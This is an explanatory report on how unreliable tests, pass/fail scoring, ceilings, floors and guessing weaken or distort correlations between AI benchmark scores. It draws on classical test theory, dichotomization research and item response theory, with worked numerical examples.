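# Pass/fail scoring, ceilings and floors as sources of attenuation in AI evaluations

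## How the quality of a test limits the correlations it can show

Researchers compare AI models using evaluations, which are sets of tasks or questions (items) with a rule for scoring the answers. Many evaluations use the simplest rule, pass/fail scoring, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, and so loses information about how good each attempt was. More information is lost when nearly every model passes the items, or nearly every model fails them, because models of quite different ability end up with the same score. Such scores correlate weakly with other scores, even when the underlying abilities are closely related. Psychologists call this shrinking of a correlation attenuation, and they have studied it since 1904.

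A poor test can mislead readers about what a behaviour requires. Even if deception depends on planning, a poor test of either one would make models' scores on the two tests barely correlate, and a reader may conclude that deception does not depend on planning.

### Scores, models and correlations

The results of a pass/fail evaluation fit in a table with one row per model, one column per item, and a 1 or 0 in every cell. Each model's score is the average of its row. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (evaluations that many groups share) and built such a table for each benchmark whose items had only two outcomes.

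To correlate two evaluations, a researcher takes models that have been scored on both and measures how closely high scores on one go with high scores on the other. The result is a number between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Each model contributes one pair of scores, so a comparison of fifteen models uses only fifteen pairs, even if each benchmark has a thousand questions.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. The tests ranked the models quite differently. Among the eight tests with sufficiently repeatable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25. The tests may measure different things or measure the same thing badly, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

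### Reliability

To choose between those readings, one needs to know how repeatable each test's scores are. Classical test theory, the standard framework in psychology, splits every observed score into a true score (the average a model would get over endless repetitions of the test) and an error that changes from one repetition to the next. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance across models:

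reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026), a study of noise in numbers computed from trained models, describes reliability as the share of measured differences that would reappear in a fresh run. A reliability of 1 means there is no error, and 0 means there is only error.

*Psychometric Tests* (Baker, 2026) converts a test's reliability, R, into the chance that the better of two randomly chosen test-takers also gets the higher score. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, which is 50 percent at R = 0, 75 percent at 0.5, 80 percent at 0.64 and 86 percent at 0.81. So even a test with a reliability of 0.81, which most people would call good, gives the worse model the higher score in about one pair out of seven.

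What counts as error depends on what the researcher means by repeating the test. If it means giving the same prompts again, a deterministic model's scores contain no error, because its answers don't change. Li and Ni therefore vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options, and treat any resulting changes as noise. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses a broader definition. For a ranking of models by their average over six benchmarks, it counts as error everything that changes a model's rank from one benchmark to another. The same scores can be reliable in one sense and unreliable in another, so a reliability figure means little without a statement of what varied.

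Longer tests are more reliable, because errors partly cancel in an average. If one measurement has reliability R, the average of K comparable measurements has reliability KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). For example, doubling the length of a test can raise its reliability from 0.64 to 0.78.

### Spearman's formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 what error does to a correlation, on a page that Del Giudice (2024), in *Disattenuation magic*, reproduces. Rearranged, his result is:

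observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they move together) divided by the product of their standard deviations (how far each set spreads out). If the errors on the two tests are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, because a lucky run on one test doesn't make a lucky run on the other more likely. But the errors increase each standard deviation by a factor of one over the square root of that test's reliability, so the correlation shrinks.

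If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.60, and the tests of them have reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the expected observed correlation is 0.60 × √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.43. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 36 percent to 19 percent. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same ability, so that the true correlation was 1, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.72.

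Using more test items, or better ones, can reduce attenuation because it raises the tests' reliabilities. Testing more models does not reduce it, because a larger sample only makes a researcher more confident of the shrunken correlation, as the teaching page *The Reliability Problem* explains.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square-root term gives an estimate of the true one, though the estimate can be badly wrong when the reliabilities are uncertain. Dementaviciute and colleagues estimated the reliability of the persuasion tests by splitting each test's data in half and checking whether the halves agreed, and kept the tests that reached 0.80. If both reliabilities are 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.31, far below the 0.7 that they take as a sign that two tests measure the same thing. Random error therefore explains little of the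 disagreement between the tests. Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some tasks and not others, which lowered the average agreement by about a quarter.

A weak correlation sometimes reflects a weak relationship between the things being measured. Desai and colleagues found weak correlations among benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal. They do not attribute these to the benchmarks' construction, because a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate with each other.

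### The same test on different models

The reliability of a benchmark depends on which models are tested, although people often speak of it as a fixed property. The variance of true scores in the definition is the variance among those models. Suppose the errors on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 4 points. In a mixed group of old, new, small and large models, true scores might have a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a reliability of 144/(144 + 16) = 0.90. Among a handful of leading models, the standard deviation of true scores might be 3 points. With the same items and the same noise, the reliability is then 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36.

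Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect on benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. In the main comparison, which covered systems from 2024 up to the current frontier, differences between systems made up 19.2 percent of the variance of individual grades on Arena-Hard and a little over 4 percent on two other benchmarks. With only ten current frontier models in the comparison, the share was between 1.9 and 4.2 percent on three of the four sets of items. Averages over many items are more reliable than individual grades. A smaller experiment, in which judges chose the better of two answers, showed the same pattern. When the evaluated system's answer came first, dropping the models from 2023 reduced the systems' share from 33.7 to 19.8 percent.

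Psychologists call a version of this the reliability paradox. Laboratory tasks that produce a clear effect in nearly everyone tend to be poor at telling people apart, because people differ so little on them. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) illustrates the paradox with simulations.

Reliability is also hard to estimate from a small group of models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability coefficient of 0.25 for a set of safety evaluations run on five models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.88, so the ranking of the models could be anywhere from worthless to rather good.

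### Random error, coarse scoring and narrow spread

Spearman's formula describes what random error does. Two other things weaken correlations, and the formula covers neither of them.

Coarse scoring can weaken a correlation in a way that the attenuation formula doesn't predict. Suppose a programming task has a time limit of sixty seconds, and one model's program finishes in three seconds while another's takes forty. Both pass, and both will pass again if rerun. The pass/fail score is perfectly repeatable, so the formula predicts no loss, but the score omits the difference in speed. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* gives an example from personality research. Among 3,032 people, scores for sociability and impulsivity correlated at 0.39. Replacing the sociability score with a label, above or below the median, lowered the correlation to 0.31. This is close to the loss of about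 a fifth that theory predicts when a normally distributed quantity is cut at its median. Karvelis and Diaconescu urge researchers to avoid such cuts wherever they can.

A narrow spread of ability among the models, called range restriction, lowers a correlation even when both tests are perfect. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.60 across a wide range of models, in a straight-line relation with even scatter around the line. If we keep only models from a band with half the original spread in the first ability, the scatter stays the same but the line covers a shorter range, so the correlation drops to about 0.35. Correcting for random error would at best recover this 0.35, the correlation among the selected models, rather than the 0.60 across the wider range. In practice, a narrow spread also lowers the tests' reliabilities, which reduces the observed correlation further.

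### Ceiling, floor and chance level

A test's difficulty can also make its scores coarse. The table gives invented scores for five models, listed in order of ability, on four tests of 100 items each.

| Model | Ability | Easy test | Middling test | Hard test, free answers | Hard test, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 97 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| B | 2 | 99 | 38 | 0 | 22 |
| C | 3 | 100 | 55 | 0 | 29 |
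| D | 4 | 100 | 71 | 1 | 24 |
| E | 5 | 100 | 86 | 3 | 26 |

The middling test separates all five models. On the easy test, models C, D and E are at the ceiling, the top of the scale, where models of different ability get the same score. On the hard test with free answers, models A, B and C are at the floor, the bottom of the scale, where the same thing happens. The remaining differences on these two tests amount to one, two or three items, and a little luck could reverse them. If every model scored 0, or every model scored 100, the correlation with another test would be undefined, because its formula would divide by a spread of zero.

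Multiple-choice tests rarely produce zeros. A model that knows nothing and picks among four options at random will get about 25 items in 100 right, which is called the chance level. This level acts as a floor, but scores there still vary by luck. On a 100-item test, luck alone gives them a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, enough to account for all the differences in the last column. The correlation of those scores with ability is exactly zero, even though they vary more than the zeros beside them.

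A ceiling or a floor, like reliability, depends on both the test and the group of models taking it. The easy test might separate a set of much weaker models very well. Desai and colleagues checked for the problem among their own models by comparing the best model's score on each benchmark with the median score. They dropped any benchmark where the gap was below 5 percent of the possible score range, which removed 4 of the 56.

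### When observed correlations come out too high

Attenuation holds on average over many imagined repetitions of a study, not in every sample, as *The Reliability Problem* tells students. In any one set of models, the errors on two tests may correlate by chance, and this happens more easily with fewer models. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts* treats an observed correlation as the attenuated correlation plus a sampling error that can be positive or negative. In the worked example above, the expected correlation was 0.43. With fifteen models, the standard error is about 0.22, so roughly one study in five would find a correlation higher than the true 0.60, and about one in twenty would find a negative one.

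The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are independent, and they often aren't. Li and Ni compared two measures of how hard training images are for a neural network. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28 because the quirks of that run affected both. Shared error adds the correlation of the errors times √((1 − reliability of test 1) × (1 − reliability of test 2)) to the observed correlation. In the worked example, an error correlation of 0.28 would raise the observed correlation from 0.43 to 0.51, and one above about 0.64 would push it past the true correlation.

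Besides a noisy run, tests can share an answer and scoring format, such as multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a language model. In the data of Desai and colleagues, benchmarks with the same format tended to correlate with one another, and format predicted the size of a correlation better than the concept they were said to measure (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis only separated benchmarks graded by a language model from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of a shared concept disappeared. Longer tests would not remove this influence, because the added items would be graded in the same way.

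## Theory: what cutting a graded result into pass and fail does to a correlation

In the personality example above, cutting a score at its median lowered its correlation with another score by about a fifth. The loss is larger when the cut lies further from the middle. If only 5 percent of models pass a task, the correlation with the pass/fail result is less than half of what it would have been with the graded result.

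### One score cut at a threshold

Suppose each model's attempt at a task has some quality X, and we want to correlate it with a score Y on another test. Assume that X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. The evaluation records only D, which is 1 if X is above a threshold c and 0 otherwise. A share p of the models pass.

To find the correlation of D with Y, we need their covariance and the standard deviation of D.

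- Models that fail have D = 0, so only the models that pass contribute to the average of D × Y. Under joint normality, models with quality X have an average Y of rX. The average of D × Y is therefore r times the average of D × X.
- For a normal distribution, the average of D × X equals φ(c), the height of the normal curve at the threshold. Because Y has a mean of 0, the covariance of D and Y is r × φ(c).
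- The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for a share p of the models and 0 for the rest is √(p(1 − p)).

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

correlation after the cut = r × φ(c) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) uses the same formula, which multiplies r by a factor that depends only on the share of models that pass.

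| Share that passes | Factor | A true correlation of 0.60 becomes | Shared variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 34% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 7% |

The factors are the same for easy tasks, so a task that 90 percent of models pass lowers the correlation as much as one that 10 percent pass. When 1 percent pass, the other ninety-nine models in every hundred get the same score.

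A point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation between a pass/fail score, coded as 1 or 0, and a graded score. Dividing it by the factor in the table gives the biserial correlation, which estimates r. In an example from the textbook chapter *Artificial Dichotomization*, a point-biserial correlation of 0.245 after a median split becomes a biserial correlation of 0.31. The division doesn't recover the lost information, so the corrected estimate from 100 people is only about as precise as one from 60 people with uncut scores.

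De Jonge, Jak and Kan (2020), in *Dealing With Artificially Dichotomized Variables in Meta-Analytic Structural Equation Modeling*, simulated collections of 44 studies, some or all of which had cut one variable into two categories, and pooled the results. With point-biserial correlations, the pooled estimate of that variable's effect was between 5 and 42 percent too low. The 42 percent figure is almost exactly what the factor of 0.58 predicts if every study cuts at 10 percent. Biserial correlations removed the bias, but larger samples would not have, for the same reason that testing more models doesn't remove attenuation.

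### Two scores cut at their medians

If both scores are pass/fail, the ordinary correlation formula gives the phi coefficient. When half of the models pass each test, phi is the share of models with matching results (two passes or two fails) minus the share with one pass and one fail.

There is a neat way to find those shares. Two jointly normal scores behave like the positions of a random point along two axes, where the cosine of the angle between the axes is r. A model gets one pass and one fail if the point lies on the positive side of one axis and the negative side of the other, and the chance of this is the angle divided by 180 degrees. For r = 0.8 the angle is about 37 degrees, so 20.5 percent of models get mixed results and 79.5 percent get matching ones. Phi is therefore 0.59. The general formula is

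phi = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

which turns a true correlation of 0.4 into 0.26, and 0.6 into 0.41.

If both results are cut at the median, the loss can be approximated by applying the factor of 0.80 twice, which multiplies r by 0.64. This is nearly right for weak correlations, and *Artificial Dichotomization* recommends it for correlations below 0.8. At 0.8 it gives 0.51 instead of 0.59, and at 1 it gives 0.64 instead of 1. The correct value there is 1 because, when two tests measure exactly the same ability and are both cut at the median, every model gets the same result on both. The psychologist Jacob Cohen applied the factor twice in a well-known 1983 paper, and MacCallum and colleagues corrected him in a footnote.

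When the cutoffs are not at the medians, there is no comparably simple formula for phi. If 10 percent of models pass each test, a true correlation of 0.8 becomes a phi of about 0.51, and 0.6 becomes about 0.32. Unequal pass rates also keep the maximum possible phi below 1, as discussed in the next section.

### What repeating the test can and cannot recover

If a model gets the same pass/fail result on every run of a task, as with the two programs that both finish within the sixty-second limit, averaging repeated runs recovers none of the information lost in the cut.

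Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009), in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, illustrate this with a questionnaire. Someone whose true opinion is 4.4 on a five-point scale has to answer 4 on every similar question. Someone at 3.7 also answers 4 each time, so adding more such questions would not distinguish the two people. They also simulated scales with 2, 7 and 15 items, all with the same cut points and no random error, and found that the number of items made practically no difference to the correlations.

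Real evaluations can do better than a single pass/fail cut because their items usually differ in difficulty, and each difficulty splits models at a different level of ability. Five tasks of increasing difficulty can sort models into six levels, even though each task is pass/fail. The average score on a benchmark with a good mix of easy and hard items may be almost continuous. A benchmark whose items are all about equally hard benefits much less from having many of them.

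Variation between attempts also helps when a model is scored over many attempts. Suppose the quality of a single attempt has a reliability of 0.80 and half of all attempts pass. MacCallum and colleagues found by simulation that cutting the quality at its median lowers the reliability of a single result to about 0.60. But over many attempts, a model's pass rate approaches its probability of passing, which is graded and here correlates with the model's underlying ability at about 0.93. A pass/fail score with no random variation would correlate with ability at only 0.80, because a model just above the threshold would always pass and get the same score as the best model.

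### A few more score levels

Much of the loss disappears if the score has more than two levels. Aguinis and colleagues simulated pairs of scores with different numbers of levels, using samples of 100,000.

| Levels on each score | True correlation 0.50 | True correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

For a true correlation of 0.80, six levels recover about three fifths of the loss and ten levels about four fifths. These figures probably understate how much a few levels can recover, because the simulation spaced the cuts evenly over a very wide range. With four levels, for example, the top and bottom levels each held only about 5 percent of the cases.

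Fewer levels are needed when the cuts are well placed. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Beyond the median split*, recommends dividing a variable into three groups and scoring them −1, 0 and 1. If the outer groups each hold 27 percent of the models, the factor that multiplies the correlation when one normal variable is cut rises from 0.80 for a median split to 0.90, and the shared variance kept rises from 64 to 81 percent. An evaluation could get close to this by scoring attempts as failed, partly successful or fully successful, if enough models land in each group. Gelman still prefers uncut scores where statistical efficiency is all that matters. Uncut scores have the largest advantage when relationships are strong, as Gary McClelland pointed out in a reply reproduced in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015). When a correlation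 is very high and a researcher needs precision, grouping the scores wastes a large part of the sample.

Aguinis and colleagues use "dichotomization" only for cuts a researcher makes after collecting the data, and call a scale with too few levels "coarse". With two levels, the arithmetic is the same in both cases. But a researcher who cut a set of runtimes at sixty seconds can go back to the original runtimes, which isn't possible if the evaluation never recorded them.

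### Missed effects and false ones

MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 cases from a population in which two variables correlate at 0.40. In their sample the correlation happened to be 0.30, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03). After they cut one variable at the median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. After they cut both, it was 0.06.

The sample was a little unlucky, but the expected loss is also large. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.40, the chance of a significant result (the power of the test) is 84 percent. It drops to 63 percent with one median split and 45 percent with two. A single split reduces power as much as discarding 18 of the 50 cases.

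In small samples, cutting scores into pass and fail sometimes raises the correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples for each of several settings. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a median split raised the correlation in 24 percent of samples. Comparisons of AI models often include far fewer than 50 models, so a higher correlation after switching to pass/fail scores is poor evidence that those scores are better.

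Cutting can also make an effect appear where none exists. MacCallum and colleagues constructed another example, with 100 cases and two predictors of an outcome. The first predictor correlated with the outcome at 0.70, the second at 0.35, and the two with each other at 0.50. A regression, which estimates the effect of each predictor while holding the other constant, gave the first a coefficient of 0.70 and the second a coefficient of zero, because the second was related to the outcome only through its overlap with the first. After median splits of both predictors, the second appeared to have an effect of its own (p = 0.02).

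This happens because cutting the first predictor into pass and fail discards information that the second predictor correlates with, so the second predictor's coefficient picks up part of the first's effect. Suppose the first predictor is planning ability, the second is general knowledge and the outcome is success at deception. If only the planning test were scored pass/fail, and half of the models passed, the coefficient for planning would fall from 0.70 to about 0.50 and the one for knowledge would rise from zero to about 0.15. A researcher could then conclude that deception draws on knowledge directly, when in this example it depends only on planning.

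### The dispute over median splits

Psychologists have kept using median splits despite such warnings. MacCallum and colleagues found at least one cut variable in 110 of 958 articles from three psychology journals, and only about a fifth of those 110 gave any reason for it. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues, 2015) defended the practice in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*.

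The defence is strongest for a common type of experiment, in which a researcher randomly assigns people to one of two conditions, measures a trait such as their enjoyment of thinking, and tests whether people high in the trait respond differently from people low in it. Random assignment makes the trait and the condition uncorrelated, so the condition can't pick up the part of the trait's effect that a median split loses. Iacobucci and colleagues simulated this design with 50, 100 and 200 participants, and the split created no false effects of the condition and no false interactions. It did weaken the estimated effect of the trait, but a larger sample can make up for the lost power, and many readers find a comparison of two groups easier to follow than a regression line.

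They accept that false effects can arise when predictors correlate, but consider them very small. In their simulations, splitting one of two predictors that correlated at 0.5 raised the other's average coefficient by only 0.043. That average includes settings where the split predictor was unrelated to the outcome, so none of its effect could shift to the other predictor. In the planning example, where the split predictor was strongly related to the outcome, the rise was about 0.15.

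McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015) replied in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology*, disputing the defence's conceptual arguments and reporting technical errors in its simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher (2015) also replied, recommending regression on the uncut scores even where the defence's assumptions hold. Iacobucci and colleagues answered in *The median split* (2015) that neither commentary threatened their findings and that median splits are fine when the predictors are uncorrelated.

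Even if they are right about that, the defence covers few of the comparisons in this report. It could apply to a study that divides models into a stronger and a weaker half, randomly assigns each model one of two prompts, and tests whether the prompt matters more in the stronger half, but not to correlations between abilities, because abilities aren't randomly assigned and tend to overlap. Iacobucci and colleagues themselves advise researchers who study individual differences to keep continuous scores.

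Their answer to the loss of power, a larger sample, also works badly for AI evaluations. There may be only fifteen or fifty models to test, and adding more would not restore the size of the correlation. They add that missed effects do little harm to science, since published research doesn't build on null results. In AI research, however, a weak correlation can be the main finding, when someone takes it to show that a behaviour doesn't need a certain ability.

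### Abilities that are not normal, or have only two values

The factors in the first table hold if the quality being cut into pass and fail is normally distributed and the other score rises linearly with it. MacCallum and colleagues agree with Cohen that only extreme departures from these assumptions would change the results much, and that such departures are uncommon in social science. AI models may be different, because a few leading models could be far ahead of many others of similar quality, which would give the distribution a long upper tail.

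If scores follow an exponential distribution, which has such a tail, and the relation is still a straight line, a median cut multiplies the correlation by 0.69, a greater loss than in the normal case. A cut that only the top 10 percent pass multiplies it by 0.77, a smaller loss than the normal 0.58, because it separates the models that are far ahead from the rest. A cut that 90 percent pass multiplies it by only 0.32, because it falls where the weaker models are crowded together. The biserial correction from the normal table can therefore overcorrect or undercorrect. If the relation is curved, a pass/fail score also hides the curve.

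The calculation changes more fundamentally when the property really has only two values. For example, a model's developers either trained it to keep a certain secret or did not, so recording this as 1 or 0 loses nothing. MacCallum and colleagues accept cuts in such cases, but want statistical evidence that the two groups exist and that the cut falls between them. This evidence has to come from something other than the cut itself, since cutting any scale in half produces two groups.

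Ulrich and Wirtz (2004), in *On the correlation of a naturally and an artificially dichotomized variable*, worked out the correlation between a variable that naturally has two values and a graded quantity that has been cut in two. They assume that the graded quantity is normally distributed within each of the two groups defined by the first variable, with the same spread but different averages. Across both groups, the graded quantity therefore follows a mixture of two normal distributions, and the factors in the first table no longer apply.

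In one of their examples, 5 percent of cases belong to the higher group, and group membership correlates with the graded quantity at 0.50. Phi, the correlation between membership and the pass/fail result, ranges from 0.07 to 0.65 depending on where the cut falls. So phi can overestimate the true correlation as well as underestimate it. Much of the variation in the graded quantity lies within the groups, and phi can be too high when the cut removes more of that variation than of the difference between the groups.

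In the example with two groups of equal size, the true correlation is 0.80, but phi, the correlation after results are cut into pass and fail, is 0.82 at one threshold and 0.22 at another. Two laboratories could therefore test the same models for the same trained-in secret, use different thresholds for counting an answer as suspicious, and report a strong relationship in one case and a weak one in the other.

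## Theory: tasks that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails

A pass/fail item helps rank models only if some of them pass it and others fail. When a share p of the models pass, the variance of the results on that item is p(1 − p). The variance is greatest, at 0.25, when half the models pass. It falls to 0.0475 when 95 or 5 percent pass, to 0.0099 when 99 or 1 percent pass, and to zero when all or none pass.

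### A shorter test than it looks

An item that every model passes adds one to every total, so the differences between totals and their correlations with other scores stay the same. Only the percentages change. Two models that are 8 items apart on a 20-item test differ by 40 percentage points. Adding 80 items that every model passes shrinks the gap to 8 points, but this change of scale does not affect correlations.

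The harm is that these items take the place of others that could have separated the models. Suppose a new benchmark has 100 useful items and a reliability of 0.90. Models then improve until all of them pass 80 of the items. The formula for test length in the first section, with K = 0.2, gives the reliability of what remains:

0.2 × 0.90 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.64

A true correlation of 0.60 with a perfectly measured outcome would have shown up as 0.60 × √0.90 = 0.57 when the benchmark was new, but now shows up as 0.60 × √0.64 = 0.48. This assumes that the 20 remaining items are as good as the average item used to be, and that the models still differ in ability as much as before.

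In a large and varied group of models, few items produce the same result for every model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models and kept 5,067 of 5,255 items after dropping such items and those without valid answers. Smaller groups lose more items. If each model has a 98 percent chance of passing an item, all 192 models would pass it only about 2 percent of the time, but a group of 15 would all pass it about 74 percent of the time.

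### Items close to the limits

Most of the variance on items that almost every model passes comes from luck. Suppose that ability is normally distributed, that the quality of an attempt correlates with ability at 0.60, and that luck on one item is independent of luck on the others. Luck then makes up 77 percent of the variance on an item that half of the models pass, and 91 percent on an item that 98 percent pass. A model that fails one item with a 98 percent pass rate has only about a 10 percent chance of failing another.

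Under these assumptions, the total score on 20 items that half of the models pass correlates with ability at 0.92. Adding 80 items of the same difficulty would raise the correlation to 0.97, but adding 80 items that 98 percent of models pass would leave it at 0.92. The easy items would still raise the total's reliability from 0.86 to 0.91, but they would do so by separating the weakest models. A model two standard deviations below average fails about 11 of the 80 easy items, while an average model fails less than one, so these items make almost no difference in the upper half of the group.

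### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory describes how a model's chance of passing depends on its ability and on the item. The two-parameter version, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to each of their benchmarks, is

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, defined as the ability at which the chance of passing is 50 percent. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and a model one unit better passes 73 percent of the time. The same one-unit improvement, from three units above the difficulty to four, raises the chance only from 95 to 98 percent.

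An item's information measures how precisely its result locates a model's ability. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, define the information in a test score as the squared slope of the score against ability, divided by the variance that luck gives the score at that ability. For a single item with a chance of passing P, the slope is a × P(1 − P) and the variance due to luck is P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives

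information = a² × P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when P, the model's probability of passing it, is one half, which happens when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. As P approaches 0 or 1, the chance variation in the result shrinks, but the squared slope of P against ability shrinks faster, so the item gives less information. At P = 0.95 an item gives 19 percent of its maximum information. At P = 0.99 it gives 4 percent, so it takes about 25 items at that level to give as much information as one well-matched item.

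The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the sum. With a = 1, a hundred items whose difficulty matches the model's ability give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that the model passes 99 percent of the time give a standard error of about 1.0. If abilities in the group have a standard deviation of 1, the second test does very little to locate the model within the group.

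An item with a pass rate near 50 percent can still be uninformative. If every model has a one-half chance of passing it, regardless of ability, the item has the largest possible variance but provides no information about ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, which means a factor of a hundred in peak information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated how much information each item provides about a model of median ability. On AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, the great majority of items provided very little, and a small number with high discrimination provided most of the total. The information was spread more evenly across items on SimpleSafety.

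The set of useful items also changes as models improve. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy at the start of the run and very hard at the end, which is why some evaluators now choose items to suit each model.

A benchmark can also have both easy and hard items but few in between. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, placed the items of 25 benchmarks on a scale of difficulty and looked for gaps. They prove that if a model improves only on questions whose difficulty falls inside a gap, its benchmark score can stay the same, however many times the evaluator runs the benchmark. This is a worst case. In the item response formula, greater ability raises the chance of passing every item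 at least slightly, so items outside the gap still give some information about models whose ability falls inside it, though less than well-matched items would.

Difficulty and discrimination are hardest to estimate for items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. If every model fails an item, its difficulty could be anything above the ability of the best model, and the usual fitting method pushes the estimate towards infinity. Estimates of discrimination can also be far too high when there are few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the items' discrimination in the second half was only 28 percent of the estimate from the first. When the researchers added assumptions that pull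 extreme estimates towards typical values, it was 68 percent.

### Guessing

To allow for guessing on multiple-choice tests, the three-parameter version of the formula, which Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) set out in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, adds a guessing parameter c, the chance of passing for a model with no relevant ability:

chance of passing = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

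With four options, c is the chance level of 0.25. A model that knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 62.5 percent on average, and the whole range of ability corresponds to scores between 25 and 100 percent.

Guessing reduces information because it flattens the curve and because some passes on hard items are lucky guesses. The table compares items with a = 1, with and without guessing.

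| Chance of knowing the answer | Information, free answer | Information, four options | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.006 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.060 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.150 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.113 | 71% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.035 | 74% |

Guessing makes the loss of information much worse at the floor than at the ceiling. Without guessing, an item that a model can solve 5 percent of the time is as informative as one it can solve 95 percent of the time. With guessing among four options, the harder item provides less than a fifth as much information as the easier one. A multiple-choice test made very hard in order to avoid a ceiling may therefore yield little information about most current models.

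Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. Their benchmarks mostly score written responses for refusal or truthfulness, so this is weak evidence about multiple-choice tests.

### The largest possible phi

When two tests are both scored pass/fail, very different pass rates limit the correlation between their results, even if luck plays no part. Suppose that 50 of 100 models pass test A and 5 pass test B. The correlation is highest if all 5 models that pass B also pass A. Even then, 45 models pass A and fail B, however closely the two abilities are related.

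To find the largest phi, the correlation between two pass/fail scores, we need the covariance, which is the share of models that pass both tests minus the product of the two pass rates. The share that passes both can be no larger than the smaller pass rate, here 0.05. The largest covariance is therefore 0.05 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. The standard deviations are √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50 and √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, so

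largest phi = 0.025 ÷ (0.50 × 0.218) = 0.23

If p is the higher of two pass rates and q is the lower, the limit is √(q(1 − p) ÷ (p(1 − q))). A finance paper, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), proves an equivalent formula and the matching lower limit.

| Pass rates | Largest possible phi |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
| 50% and 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% and 5% | 0.23 |
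| 50% and 1% | 0.10 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.11 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.05 |

The last row is the most misleading. If 95 percent of models pass a planning test and 5 percent succeed at a deception task, phi cannot exceed about 0.05, even if every model that succeeds at the deception task also passes the planning test.

Dividing phi by its largest possible value can greatly overstate the correlation between two abilities when the pass rates are far apart. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, describe this measure and note advice in the literature to use it cautiously in such cases. For example, if two normally distributed abilities correlate at 0.60 and the pass rates are 50 and 5 percent, phi is about 0.20 and its largest possible value is about 0.23. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.87, well above the true correlation of 0.60.

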